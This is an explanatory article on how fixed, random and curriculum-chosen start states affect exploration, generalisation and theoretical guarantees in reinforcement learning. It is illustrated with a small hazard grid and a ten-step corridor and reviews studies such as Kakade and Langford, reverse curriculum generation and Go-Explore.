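# Random and Fixed Start States in Reinforcement Learning: Exploration, Generalisation and the Testing of Safety-Constrained Agents

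## What are start states, and what does it mean to fix or randomise them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the environment moves to a new situation and returns a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Training normally comes in episodes, such as one game of chess or one attempt by a robot to cross a room. Each episode begins with a reset, in which the environment places the agent in a situation called the start state.

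A programmer can write the reset so that every episode begins in the same state (a fixed start) or in a state drawn at random from many (a random start). This choice matters because an agent learns from the states it visits, and where its episodes begin strongly influences which states those are. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, a study of design choices in simulated walking tasks, describe the effect of this choice on training as often neglected.

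### States, policies and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

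A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, so that later rewards count for less. The value V^π(s) is the expected return of an episode that starts in s and follows π.

Value is therefore a separate number for each start. To give a policy a single score, one has to average over starts:

J(π) = E[V^π(s0)], with s0 drawn from ρ.

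Here ρ is the start-state distribution, which gives the probability that an episode starts in each state. With a fixed start, ρ assigns probability 1 to one state, and J(π) is the value of that state under π.

In this small example grid, cells have coordinates (column, row), counted from the bottom left. The start corner S is (1,1), the goal G is (5,5), and the cells marked H, at (3,3), (3,4) and (2,4), are hazards.

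```
row 5    .   .   .   .   G
row 4    .   H   H   .   *
row 3    .   .   H   .   *
row 2    .   .   .   .   *
row 1    S   *   *   *   *
col      1   2   3   4   5
```

The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right. Every move succeeds unless it is into the outer wall, in which case the agent stays where it is. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Entering a hazard also ends the episode, with no reward and a cost of 1. The three hazards and the goal leave 21 safe cells where the agent must choose a move, and it can reach the goal from any of them without entering a hazard.

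The stars mark one good policy's route from the corner, along the bottom row and up the right column. The route takes eight moves, the fewest possible, and passes through 8 of the 21 safe cells (38%). No cell on it is next to a hazard.

Suppose this policy also takes a shortest hazard-free route from every other cell, and that γ = 0.9. An agent that starts d moves from the goal then earns a return of 0.9^d. If it always starts in the corner, J is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. If its start is drawn uniformly from all 21 safe cells, J is about 0.65. The policy is the same in both cases, but the random starts are on average 4.3 moves from the goal instead of eight. Scores under different start distributions are therefore not comparable as measures of skill.

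### Where the agent spends its time

The visitation distribution is the share of time that a policy spends in each state, given where its episodes start. For episodes of a fixed length H, *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019) uses the plain average of the state probabilities over the H steps. Work with discounted returns usually gives step t the weight (1 − γ)γ^t instead. He and Cevher (2023), in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, write the discounted version as a balance of flows:

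λ(s) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) λ(s′, a′).

The left side is the share of time the agent spends in state s. The first term on the right covers episodes that begin in s, which happens with probability μ(s), and the sum covers arrivals from every state s′ and action a′. Since the sum cannot be negative, the agent spends at least (1 − γ)μ(s) of its time in s under any policy.

In the grid, an agent that follows the starred route spends 10% of its discounted time in the corner, 9% in the next cell, and so on down to 4.8% in (5,4). It spends the remaining 43% at the goal, where it is counted as staying once it arrives, and no time in the other 13 safe cells. If the reset draws uniformly from all 21 safe cells, the agent spends at least 0.1/21 of its discounted time, or about 0.5%, in each.

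Coverage is a related idea. It is the share of states, or of state-action pairs, that appear in the training data, so it describes the data rather than a policy. The starred route covers 38% of the safe cells but under 10% of the state-action pairs (8 of 84), because the agent tries only one of the four moves in each cell it visits. Real training data usually cover more, since a learner experiments before its behaviour settles.

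How much coverage an agent needs depends on where it will start. In research on offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed store of recorded experience, theorists distinguish full coverage from coverage of a single optimal policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Linear-Programming with Error-Bound Induced Constraints* (2022) reports that methods which assume the worst about whatever the data leave uncertain can work with only the second, though they need further technical assumptions. But the states that an optimal policy visits depend on where it starts. Data on the eight starred cells may be enough for an agent that always begins in the corner, but they are no use to one that begins in the top left cell (1,5), because its shortest route runs along the top row.

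In the constrained MDPs used in safety research, the environment reports a cost for unsafe events separately from reward, and the agent must maximise its return while keeping its expected cost within a budget. In the most common version, as set out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), the agent maximises the reward value V_r^π(ρ) subject to V_c^π(ρ) ≤ ξ, where V_c is the expected discounted sum of costs and ξ is the budget. Stricter versions require the total cost to stay within the budget with probability one, or set a limit for every step. In the common version, both the reward value and the constraint are averages over ρ, so the best permitted policy can change when the start states change.

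### Three distributions under one symbol

Textbook notation for an MDP includes at most one start distribution. Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, add one to the definition only when it matters to the discussion. In practice there are three start distributions, and they are easy to confuse.

Training starts, written μ, are the states the reset produces while the agent learns. Test starts are the states an evaluator uses to measure the finished policy. Deployment starts are the states the agent starts from in actual use, and they should supply the ρ in J(π) unless the goal is performance on the benchmark itself. In chess all three are the same, because every game opens from the same position. They may differ for a household robot. Its makers might train and test it from the charging dock, but its owner might switch it on in an upstairs bathroom.

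Matching μ to the expected deployment starts is a sensible default, especially when a neural network has to generalise from the states in its data, but it isn't required. A simulator can begin training episodes in states that ordinary operation seldom reaches, and an evaluator can still score the resulting policy under ρ. However, a test whose starts cover only part of ρ cannot establish the deployment score.

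The simplest reset returns the same state every time. Simulated control tasks often add a little noise to that state. In PyBullet, a widely used physics simulator, the default walking tasks draw each joint angle uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. Reda and colleagues call such starts nearly deterministic, and for most purposes they can be treated as fixed. In their own experiments, Reda and colleagues widen the range with a parameter κ. The reset draws each joint angle between κ times the joint's lower limit and κ times its upper limit, so κ = 0 gives a single pose and κ = 1 can give any pose within the joint limits. These changes to the reset affect which states reach the learning algorithm, but not the physics.

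A third option is to draw the start state uniformly from all allowed states, so that each safe cell in the grid has probability 1/21. This requires knowing in advance which states to allow, which can be hard outside a toy problem. Finally, an algorithm can choose the start states during training, for example by starting more often in states from which the agent still fails.

Theorists also study an extreme case, the generative model, a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any given state and action. Every step is in effect a reset. Agarwal and colleagues analyse the procedure that queries each state-action pair N times. In the grid, this would take 84 × N samples and guarantee that every pair is covered.

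### A random start as a fixed start in disguise

*Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) assumes a fixed start state and explains why this loses no generality for ordinary MDPs. Any such problem whose first state is drawn from a distribution μ can be rewritten with a fixed start by adding a dummy state where every episode begins. Every action in the dummy state earns zero reward and leads to state s with probability μ(s), and no action in any state leads back to it.

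The new problem has a fixed start state but is otherwise the same as the old one. The dummy state gives no reward and delays all other rewards by one step, so its value under a policy π is γJ(π). Multiplying every policy's score by the same γ doesn't change their ranking. In the grid, the dummy state would be an extra state outside the board that leads to each of the 21 starting cells with equal probability.

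A problem with a random start therefore belongs to the same class of decision problem as one with a fixed start. The waiting room and the corner differ in where the first transition puts the agent, and hence in which cells receive data. An agent that starts in the corner must reach (2,3) through its own moves, whereas one that starts in the waiting room is sent there in one episode out of 21 on average, whatever it has learned.

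Two theoretical results show what follows for learning, and they look at first as if they disagree. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an algorithm that keeps a probability distribution over possible environments, samples one of them for each episode and follows the policy that is optimal in the sample. The main proofs assume a fixed, known start. An appendix replaces it with draws from an unknown distribution μ and arrives at the same guarantee, with no extra term for having to estimate μ. The algorithm doesn't need to know μ, because planning yields a policy for every state and the agent sees its start before it acts. (The argument requires that μ carry no information about the environment. If it does, the algorithm has to take the observed start into account before it samples.)

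*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020), by contrast, constructs a problem in which the choice of start states strongly affects learning. The reset draws each episode's start state uniformly at random. In each state, one special action reaches the goal with probability 1/B, every other action does so with a slightly lower probability, and an agent that misses the goal stays where it is. Nothing the agent learns in one state helps in another, so its loss in a state while learning depends on how often episodes start there. With K episodes and n states, a typical state is drawn about K/n times. With a fixed start, all K episodes would take place in one state, so the agent would learn that state far faster but learn nothing about the rest.

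The two results are compatible because both measure regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return, summed over the episodes that took place. Regret therefore doesn't depend on how well the policy would do in states that no episode started in or reached. An agent can be guaranteed low regret when it starts from the corner, yet may not have learned how to act on most of the board.

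### One policy is optimal everywhere, but a learner may not find it

It might seem that an agent would need one policy for the corner and another for (1,5). In an MDP without constraints it does not. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a single deterministic policy maximises the value of every state at once. The proof goes through the action value Q*(s, a), the best expected return after taking action a in state s. Up to a scaling factor on rewards, it satisfies

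Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. No start distribution appears in the equation. Because the future depends on the past only through the current state, the best move in (4,2) is the same whether the episode began there or in the corner. A policy that takes the action with the highest Q* in each state is then optimal from all of them.

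If P and r are known, finding Q* is routine. We start with a table of zeros and repeatedly update every entry using the right-hand side of the equation. Each sweep through the table multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps are enough to bring it below 1% of its initial size.

A learning agent is not given P and r. It learns from samples, and it can correct an entry in its table of action values only from data that bear on that entry. Agarwal and colleagues also give a bound, due to Singh and Yee, on how much value a policy loses by acting on an approximate table. The loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the table, or 20 times that error when γ = 0.9. Because the bound depends on the largest error, one badly wrong entry, for a state-action pair that never came up in training, is enough to make it useless for the whole policy.

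A fixed start has a further problem that unlimited data would not remove. The objective does not depend on the agent's moves in most of the board. If a policy follows the starred route in the grid, J from the corner is 0.43, the maximum, whatever moves it makes in the other 13 safe cells. With four possible moves in each cell, there are 4^13 combinations, so about 67 million deterministic policies tie for first place. One of them takes a shortest safe route from every cell, and another walks into a hazard from every off-route cell that adjoins one. Under a uniform start, each safe cell has a weight of 1/21 in the score, so the second policy scores lower than the first.

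## Do random starts make exploration easier?

An agent that always starts far from the goal may go a very long time without seeing a reward, and it has nothing to learn from until it does. Random starts can remove this obstacle because some of them lie close to the goal. How much they help depends on the environment, and the difference can be enormous where exploration from a fixed start is hard.

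### A chain of ten steps

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, ten steps from a goal worth a reward of 1. In each position, one action takes it a step closer and the other ends the episode with no reward. We leave out discounting, so the value of a position is the probability of reaching the goal from it.

Before it has learned anything, the agent picks each action with probability 1/2. From the far end it must pick the right one ten times in a row, which happens with probability (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. If the reset instead places it in one of the ten positions at random, its chance of success is the average of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to 1/1024, or about 10%. The first success therefore takes 1,024 episodes on average with the fixed start and about ten with random starts.

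Under random starts, half of the early successes begin one step from the goal, and 88% begin within three steps. An untrained agent that starts at the far end still has a 1/1024 chance of reaching the goal. Random starts solve this problem only once learned values spread back from states near the goal to those farther away.

Q-learning is a standard method that keeps a table of action values. In a deterministic corridor, the agent can replace the entry for each move it makes with the reward it received plus the best value listed for the next state. The first success sets the value of stepping forward from position 1, which is next to the goal, to 1. The next time the agent steps from position 2 to position 1, it copies that 1 into the entry for stepping forward from position 2. It later learns the value for position 3 in the same way. The agent picks the action with the higher value and chooses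 at random only when the two are equal, so it stops making mistakes in each position as soon as it has learned the value there.

Each of these ten updates requires an episode in which the agent steps forward from the right position. With random starts, each update takes between 10 and 20 episodes on average, and the whole chain takes about 116. With the fixed start, the agent has to reach the position from the far end by luck, so the updates take an average of 1,024 episodes, then 512, 256 and so on down to 2, for a total of 2,046. For a chain of 20 steps, the totals are 432 with random starts and about 2.1 million with the fixed start. An agent that credits every move of a successful episode at once would make all ten updates at its first success from the far end, but reaching that success still takes 1,024 episodes on average.

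The corridor was designed to be hard to explore, since a single mistake ends the attempt. Exploration can also be very slow when no action is fatal. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right, towards the goal. An agent that chooses at random needs about 10^15 steps to reach the goal from the left end. But in an open room without hazards, the time a random walk needs to reach a given cell grows only polynomially with the size of the room, so random starts can help much less.

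### Exploring starts

The textbook version of this idea is called exploring starts. It is used in Monte Carlo control, a family of methods in which the agent plays each episode to the end, records the return that followed each state-action pair, and averages these returns over many episodes. The agent then changes its policy to take the action with the highest average in each state. But such a policy always takes the same action in a given state, so the agent stops collecting data on the alternatives.

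Under exploring starts, every episode begins with a random state and a random first action, and every state-action pair has a positive probability of coming first. The agent then follows its policy.

The random first action is essential. Suppose the agent in the corridor begins with a policy of ending the episode in every position. With random start states alone, it would never earn a reward, because it would end every episode immediately. With exploring starts, there are 20 possible pairs of starting position and first action, so "step forward from position 1" comes up once in 20 episodes on average and earns a return of 1. The agent then changes its policy in position 1, after which an episode that begins with a forward step from position 2 also reaches the goal. Each of the ten changes takes 20 episodes on average, so the agent learns to step forward from every position in an average of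 200 episodes.

Under the exploring-starts assumption, the agent keeps collecting data on every state-action pair even though its policy is deterministic. Without it, the agent has to take some random actions during its episodes, and its averages then describe a policy that sometimes chooses worse actions in order to explore. In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) partly named their method after exploring starts, but they call the original a theoretical assumption. A simulator can satisfy the assumption, though most physical systems can't.

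### Where the start distribution enters the guarantees

In a large problem, an agent cannot be expected to visit every state-action pair. Theorists instead try to bound how far from optimal its policy can be if training stops when the agent finds little left to improve. Kakade and Langford show that this bound depends on where the training episodes began. They assume access to a restart distribution, which means the programmer can draw the agent's next state from a chosen distribution μ.

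Their argument starts from a weakness in policy gradient methods. These methods adjust the action probabilities directly, in whatever direction raises the score fastest. If the agent stores its probabilities in a table, the gradient for action a in state s is

1/(1 − γ) × d(s) × Q^π(s, a),

where d is the visitation distribution of the current policy, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s and following π afterwards. In a state that the agent never visits, the gradient is zero. On the 50-state chain, an agent that estimates the gradient from its own experience would get zero until it first reached the goal. Kakade and Langford point out that zero is quite an accurate estimate of the gradient's size, since the true gradient is tiny, but it gives no information about the direction.

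An agent can also lose coverage it had at the beginning. In one two-state example, the agent first spends 80% of its time in one state and 20% in the other. As it learns to stay in the first state, its time in the second falls to as little as one step in ten million. It almost stops learning in the second state, and its average reward plateaus for millions of steps.

Kakade and Langford propose training on a more uniform start distribution μ, even if the agent is evaluated from other start states. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, repeatedly looks for a policy that improves on the current one and mixes a small proportion of it into the current one. It stops when the best available improvement, averaged over the states that the agent visits when starting from μ, is below a threshold ε. The choice of μ affects the quality of the final policy but not the limit on the number of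 rounds.

The proof takes four steps. Let π* be an optimal policy and d* its visitation distribution when episodes start from ρ.

1. The shortfall J(π*) − J(π) equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of π*'s actions over π's, weighted by d*. (The advantage of an action is how much more return it brings than following π from the same state.)
2. When the algorithm stops, the remaining advantages are small on average, but the average uses the learner's own visitation d(s) as weights.
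3. To get from one set of weights to the other, we multiply by the largest value of d*(s)/d(s).
4. Since the agent spends at least (1 − γ)μ(s) of its time in s under any policy, this ratio is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest value of d*(s)/μ(s).

The result is

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε/(1 − γ)² × max d*(s)/μ(s).

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues call the last factor the distribution mismatch coefficient in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019). It is large when the optimal policy spends much of its time in a state where training episodes seldom begin, and infinite when they never begin there. If training episodes are equally likely to begin in any state, the coefficient can't exceed the number of states. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) gives the same limit.

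In the 21-cell grid, the agent can spend at most all of its time in one cell, so the coefficient for uniform starts is at most 1 ÷ (1/21) = 21. (We can leave out the goal and the hazards because the agent has nothing to decide there.) The true value is 0.1 × 21 = 2.1, because the starred route's largest visitation share is the 10% in the corner. This table compares four choices of training starts for an agent that will always start in the corner after training.

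| Training starts μ | Mismatch coefficient | Cell with the largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Always the corner | infinite | every other starred cell |
| Half corner, half uniform over 21 cells | 3.8 | (2,1) |
| Uniform over 21 cells | 2.1 | the corner |
| Uniform over the 8 starred cells | 0.8 | the corner |

Training only from the corner gives the worst guarantee, although it matches the deployment starts exactly. Getting the guarantee in the best row requires knowing the optimal route in advance, but Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of which states good policies visit, which is one way to choose better starts than random ones.

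If the coefficient is infinite, the theorem gives no guarantee, but plenty of agents still learn good routes from a single corner. To test whether the dependence is real, Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain with four actions per state, only one of which leads towards the reward, and a fixed start at the far end. On a chain of about 1,000 states, if the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the exact gradient is smaller than 10^−119, while the policy's return is at least 125 below the best possible. A method that stops when the gradient is small would therefore stop immediately.

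They also prove how the coefficient affects training time. For projected gradient ascent, which follows the gradient and then corrects the result back to valid probabilities, the number of updates that guarantees a policy within ε of optimal is proportional to the square of the coefficient:

64 γ |S| |A| / ((1 − γ)^6 ε²) × (mismatch coefficient)².

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the grid with uniform starts and ε = 0.1, the formula gives roughly two trillion updates. This is unrealistically high for 21 cells, so the formula helps show what makes a problem harder but can't be used to forecast training time.

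Two of their other results limit how much we can conclude from this. The natural policy gradient rescales each update so that the visitation shares cancel out, and its guarantee doesn't contain the mismatch coefficient. With the same γ and ε, 2,000 updates are enough. But this assumes exact gradients, which here means knowing the advantage of every action in every reachable state. An agent in the corner doesn't have that information. When the agent has to approximate the advantages, the guarantee includes the coefficient again, and it multiplies the approximation error.

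Agarwal and colleagues also note that their chain is hard only for methods that rely on the gradient. Algorithms built for exploration, such as E³ and R-MAX, keep track of what they have not yet tried and seek it out. They solve the chain from its fixed start with a number of samples that grows only polynomially. Random starts therefore substitute for deliberate exploration, and they matter most to agents that don't explore deliberately.

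### Experiments on grids

*Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, compared the two approaches directly in a grid of four rooms with two goals. One goal was ten steps from the start and worth 5, and the other was 17 steps away and worth 10. Each move had a 1/3 chance of turning into one of the other three moves. All the agents learned with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning, and took a random action 2% of the time.

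The agents differed only in how they explored. The plain agent always began in the same state. A second received a bonus reward for actions it had rarely taken. A third restarted in states it had already reached, choosing each with probability inversely proportional to its number of visits, and a fourth combined this with the bonus. For comparison, Jordan and his co-authors ran the plain agent with starts drawn uniformly from the whole state space. Each version ran 100 times.

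Jordan and colleagues measured the return from the normal start state, as a benchmark would, and also the distance between the agent's values and the optimal ones:

√( Σ (v(s) − v*(s))² ), summed over all states.

Only the second measure reflects poor values in rooms the agent never enters. On the distance measure, the exploration methods improved the policy over larger regions of the grid, and the restart methods improved it over the largest. Restarting in rarely visited states worked about as well as uniform starts, so it may be useful when the states can't be listed in advance. Jordan and colleagues conclude that control over the start distribution is probably essential for learning a good policy across the whole state space.

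That conclusion is narrow because the distance gives every state equal weight, which favours agents that start everywhere. The distance matters little to someone who will only use the agent from one start state. None of the methods came close to the optimal values. The experimenters suspected that this was partly because the constant step size keeps the estimates fluctuating, but they did not test this.

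Another of their experiments, which bears more directly on exploration, compared the bonus alone with the bonus plus restarts and measured how much time each agent spent in the room farthest from the start. The agent with restarts spent more time there at every bonus size and level of randomness they tried. The bonus was also hard to set. If it was too small, the agent settled for the nearby goal, and if it was very large, the agent practically ignored the goals until the bonus had worn off.

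*Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Alver and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence from a harder task, although start states were not its subject. Agents had to cross 12 × 12 grids in which each cell had a 40% chance of containing lava. Entering lava ended the episode, but there was always a path to the goal. The agent always started on the opposite side from the goal in tests, but in training the researchers started it at a uniformly random position to speed up learning.

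Zhao and colleagues repeated the training with the same starts as in the tests, using 50 training layouts and 20 runs per agent, to check that this choice hadn't distorted their comparison of algorithms. Their conclusions about which algorithms generalised best didn't change, but the learning curves rose more slowly, even though training from the test starts might seem an advantage. They attribute the slowdown to harder exploration, which fits the ten-step chain, since a wrong step into lava is punished in the same way. They show the slowdown only as curves and don't report its size, so the result is evidence for the direction of the effect and little more.

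### What random starts cost

With random starts, some of the training goes to states that don't matter. In the grid, uniform starts put 62% of episodes off the starred route, where an agent deployed from the corner need never go. This waste matters little on a small board, but it can grow until it cancels the benefit. Suppose the reset in the ten-step corridor can also place the agent in dead ends from which it can't reach the goal. If there are N positions in total, the agent's chance of success from a random start is about 1/N. With more than 1,023 positions, this is lower than its 1/1024 chance from the far end. The theory has the same limit, since the upper bound on the mismatch coefficient for uniform starts rises with the number of states. For a robot with dozens of joints, most uniformly random poses are ones it would never take while doing its job.

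Random starts can also make learning harder for a neural network with limited capacity. Such a network has far fewer parameters than there are states, and making its estimates more accurate in one place often makes them less accurate elsewhere. The training objective gives more weight to states the agent visits more often, and the start distribution changes those weights. A table of values avoids this problem because, as Tavakoli and colleagues explain, updating one entry leaves the others unchanged, so practice in extra states can only help the states that matter.

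Random starts can backfire when a network can't tell certain states apart. Suppose it can't distinguish one cell on the route, where the agent should go up, from three cells off the route, where it should go left. An agent that always starts in the corner meets only the first cell and learns to go up. Under random starts, the other three cells may together count for more in training, which makes left the best single action. The agent then does better on average over its training starts but fails from the corner. Kakade and Langford warn of the same danger for any restricted class of policies. They suggest including some of the original starts in the start distribution μ, which changes the quality of the final policy only slightly. Tavakoli and colleagues do the same, and add that large networks often have enough capacity for the problem not to matter.

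The last drawback is that someone has to be able to put the agent in the chosen state. Kakade and Langford describe their restart distribution as a slightly weaker requirement than a full generative model, but a much stronger one than learning from a single stretch of experience without resets. In a simulator, one command resets the agent to any stored state. A physical robot has to drive to its next start or wait for someone to carry it, and no one can place it in the middle of a fall with the right speed in every joint.

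Even in a simulator, a random set of joint angles may put a robot's leg through the floor, which is an invalid state. Tavakoli and colleagues think the valid states are rarely known in advance, so they keep a memory of states the agent has already visited and restart some episodes from there. This guarantees valid starts, but the agent can only start from states it has already reached, and someone still has to choose among them.

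## Can start states be chosen better than at random?

A uniform draw does not depend on what the agent can already do. In the ten-step corridor, the agent learned the whole chain from random starts in about 116 episodes, but only ten of those episodes changed its table. If each episode instead begins in the unlearned position nearest the goal, the agent needs one correct guess, which takes two episodes on average, and it already knows the rest of the way. It then learns the ten-step chain in 20 episodes on average, and a 20-step chain in 40, compared with 432 with uniform starts.

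Choosing start states, however, requires knowing which position comes next. Methods for choosing them get this information from the location of the goal, a record of where the agent has been, or an example of the task done well.

### Working outwards from the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, begin training next to the goal and move the starts away from it as the agent improves. They need a simulator that can reset to any state, and one example of a state in which the task is complete. Starting from that state, their algorithm repeats three steps:

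1. Reset the agent to one of the current starts, take 50 random actions and record the states it passes through. Do this until there are 10,000 states.
2. Draw 200 of these states, add 100 from a store of earlier useful starts, and train the agent on episodes that begin in them.
3. Keep the starts from which the agent reached the goal in 10% to 90% of its attempts, and go back to step 1.

If the agent succeeds from a start state less than 10% of the time, it sees too little reward to learn from, and if it succeeds more than 90% of the time, it has little left to learn. The 100 older starts keep it from forgetting what it has mastered. The algorithm finds new starts by taking random actions because any state the agent reaches by moving is valid.

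Florensa and colleagues tested this on two mazes, one for a point and one for a four-legged robot, and on two robot-arm tasks, placing a ring on a peg and turning a key in a lock. They drew the test start states uniformly from a region around the goal. The baseline agent also trained on uniform starts, so its training matched the tests, but it did worse than the agent with the curriculum on all four tasks. The baseline succeeded in about 10% of tests with the ring and 2% with the key, almost always when the ring was already on the peg or the key was nearly in place. The agent with the curriculum learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts.

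In the point maze, the uniform baseline did well in some runs and badly in others. Few episodes in the first batch reached the goal, and if these all came from the same side of it, the agent learned to move in that one direction from everywhere. In the four-legged robot's maze, where the starts covered a smaller area, uniform starts mainly slowed learning.

Each curve averages only five runs, and the arm's test states were approximately uniform. Most random joint angles are impossible, so the researchers generated the test states by long random walks from the goal. The ring was already on the peg in 14% of the ring states, and the key was somewhere in the keyhole in 22% of the key states. A truly uniform test would probably have been harder for both agents. The curriculum's start states came from the same kind of random walk, which may have favoured the curriculum.

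When the researchers removed the success filter in step 3, the agent learned more slowly but still beat the uniform baseline. So part of the benefit comes from growing the set of start states outwards, and part from skipping starts that are too easy or too hard.

The method also assumes that random actions can lead from the goal to every start and back. This assumption fails in the ten-step corridor, where no action leads away from the goal, and would also fail in a task where something breaks or falls. The starts also spread in all directions, so if the agent will only be deployed from one distant corner, much of the training can happen in irrelevant places.

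### Restarting from memory

If nobody can supply a goal state, the agent can restart from states it remembers visiting. Tavakoli and colleagues tried three rules for choosing among them. The first draws uniformly from recent states. The second favours states where the agent's value estimate proved most wrong one step later. The third draws from states in the most rewarding episodes so far. Under each rule, 10% of the training steps came from restarted episodes, and the rest came from episodes that began from the normal start distribution.

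They compared these rules with PPO, a standard policy gradient method, run from normal starts only. The gains were small on a simple running task and larger on a simulated humanoid. Uniform restarts did better than error-weighted ones on the humanoid but slightly worse on the running task.

The third rule made the most difference in a task where a robot arm earns a reward only for throwing a ball into a target. All 42 runs with restarts learned to hit the target in just under half of the attempts, while 80% of runs without restarts learned nothing useful. However, the experimenters included only the roughly one in ten runs in which the arm happened to hit the target within the first 50,000 steps. The result therefore shows only how well an agent can build on a lucky early success.

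Restarting from the best episodes can also bias training. If the goal changes from episode to episode, episodes with easy goals score highest and soon fill the memory. To limit this, Tavakoli and colleagues store each restarted episode under the original episode it came from, and cap the number stored under each original.

Go-Explore takes the use of memory further by grouping similar states into cells and keeping an archive of the cells it has reached. It returns to a promising cell without exploring on the way, then explores from there. Its designers tested it on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two Atari games in which rewards are very rare. It averaged over 400,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* puts the best previous average on that game at 11,347, and reports that no earlier algorithm had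 scored above zero on Pitfall. That version of Go-Explore used simulator resets to find a good sequence of moves, then trained a policy to imitate it.

A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), learns to return to a chosen cell through its own actions. It averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, so resets aren't essential, though they save time. However, it used cells defined with knowledge of the games, so it is hard to say how much of the score comes from the restarts. Neither version was compared with uniform starts, which would require a list of the games' valid states.

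### Starting where the data are thinnest

In the four-room grid from the previous section, Jordan and his co-authors restarted agents in cells with few visits. A motor or a robot rarely returns to exactly the same state, so counting visits doesn't work there. Schenke and Wallscheid (2021), in *Improved Exploring Starts by Kernel Density Estimation-Based State-Space Coverage Acceleration*, estimate how crowded each region is instead. They place a small bell curve g of width b on each of the N states in memory and add the curves up:

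ĉ(x) = 1/(N b) × Σ g((x − x_i)/b).

The next episode begins in the state x where c*(x) − ĉ(x) is largest. Here c* is the coverage the designer wants, which is uniform unless the designer decides that some regions matter more.

Schenke and Wallscheid compared this rule with uniform starts, training 50 agents each way on three simulated tasks. In mountain car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In the third task, the agent makes the current in an electric motor follow a changing target. Scores are percentages of the highest theoretically possible return, and the spread is the gap between the upper and lower quartiles.

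| Task | Median, uniform starts | Median, density-based starts | Spread, uniform starts | Spread, density-based starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 91.9 | 92.2 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| Cartpole | 77.7 | 77.3 | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| Motor current | 79.6 | 88.3 | 9.2 | 1.7 |

The motor result is convincing. Schenke and Wallscheid also report a statistically significant improvement in the mean for the other two tasks, though they admit that this seems generous for cartpole. Their confidence intervals are far too narrow for 50 agents whose results vary this much, probably because the calculation treats all 50,000 test episodes as independent even though each agent supplied 1,000 of them. I consider the results on both tasks close to a tie.

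The rule needs known limits on the state space, and on real equipment it also needs a simple controller to drive the system to the chosen start. It doesn't change the reward, so it doesn't distort the task as an exploration bonus can. But with a uniform c*, it wastes training on irrelevant states, just as uniform starts do.

### Starting on a good policy's path

According to Kakade and Langford's theory, it is better to start in the states that an optimal policy visits, because this keeps the mismatch coefficient low. Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a simulation where a gripper moves a mug to one of four coasters. One agent trained from the standard start distribution, and the other from states drawn from an optimal policy's visits. In tests from the standard starts, the second agent learned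 faster and finished nearly 18% better. They didn't test uniform starts, so the result doesn't show whether the optimal policy's states are better than those too.

Nobody has the optimal policy before training, but a few demonstrations can substitute for it. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) starts the agent near the end of one recorded game and moves the start back whenever the agent succeeds often enough. At first the agent starts in front of a key and only has to jump. Later it starts below a ladder, then before a skull it must jump over, then on a rope farther back. In the corridor, this method gives the 20-episode schedule from the beginning of this section. It works there even though the walk back from the goal does not, because the demonstration already contains every position.

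Even with demonstrations, someone must choose which of their states to start from. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, studied this choice in a maze whose two halves meet at a narrow bridge between lava pits. They drew start states from about 150 recorded states, roughly one demonstration's worth. After each episode, the algorithm gives the episode's start state the weight (H − L)/H, where L is the length of the episode and H the maximum length, and adjusts the weights of nearby states in the same direction. Shorter episodes therefore give their start states more weight. These episodes usually end with the agent falling into the lava, so it practises more often around the bridge.

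Two other rules, a uniform draw from the demonstration states and a draw that at first favoured states near the goal, were far slower and produced no good policy within the 300,000 training steps. The choice of start states can therefore matter a lot even when they all lie on a good path. The comparison used a single maze, though with 25 runs per method, and the uniform draw covered only the demonstration, not the whole maze.

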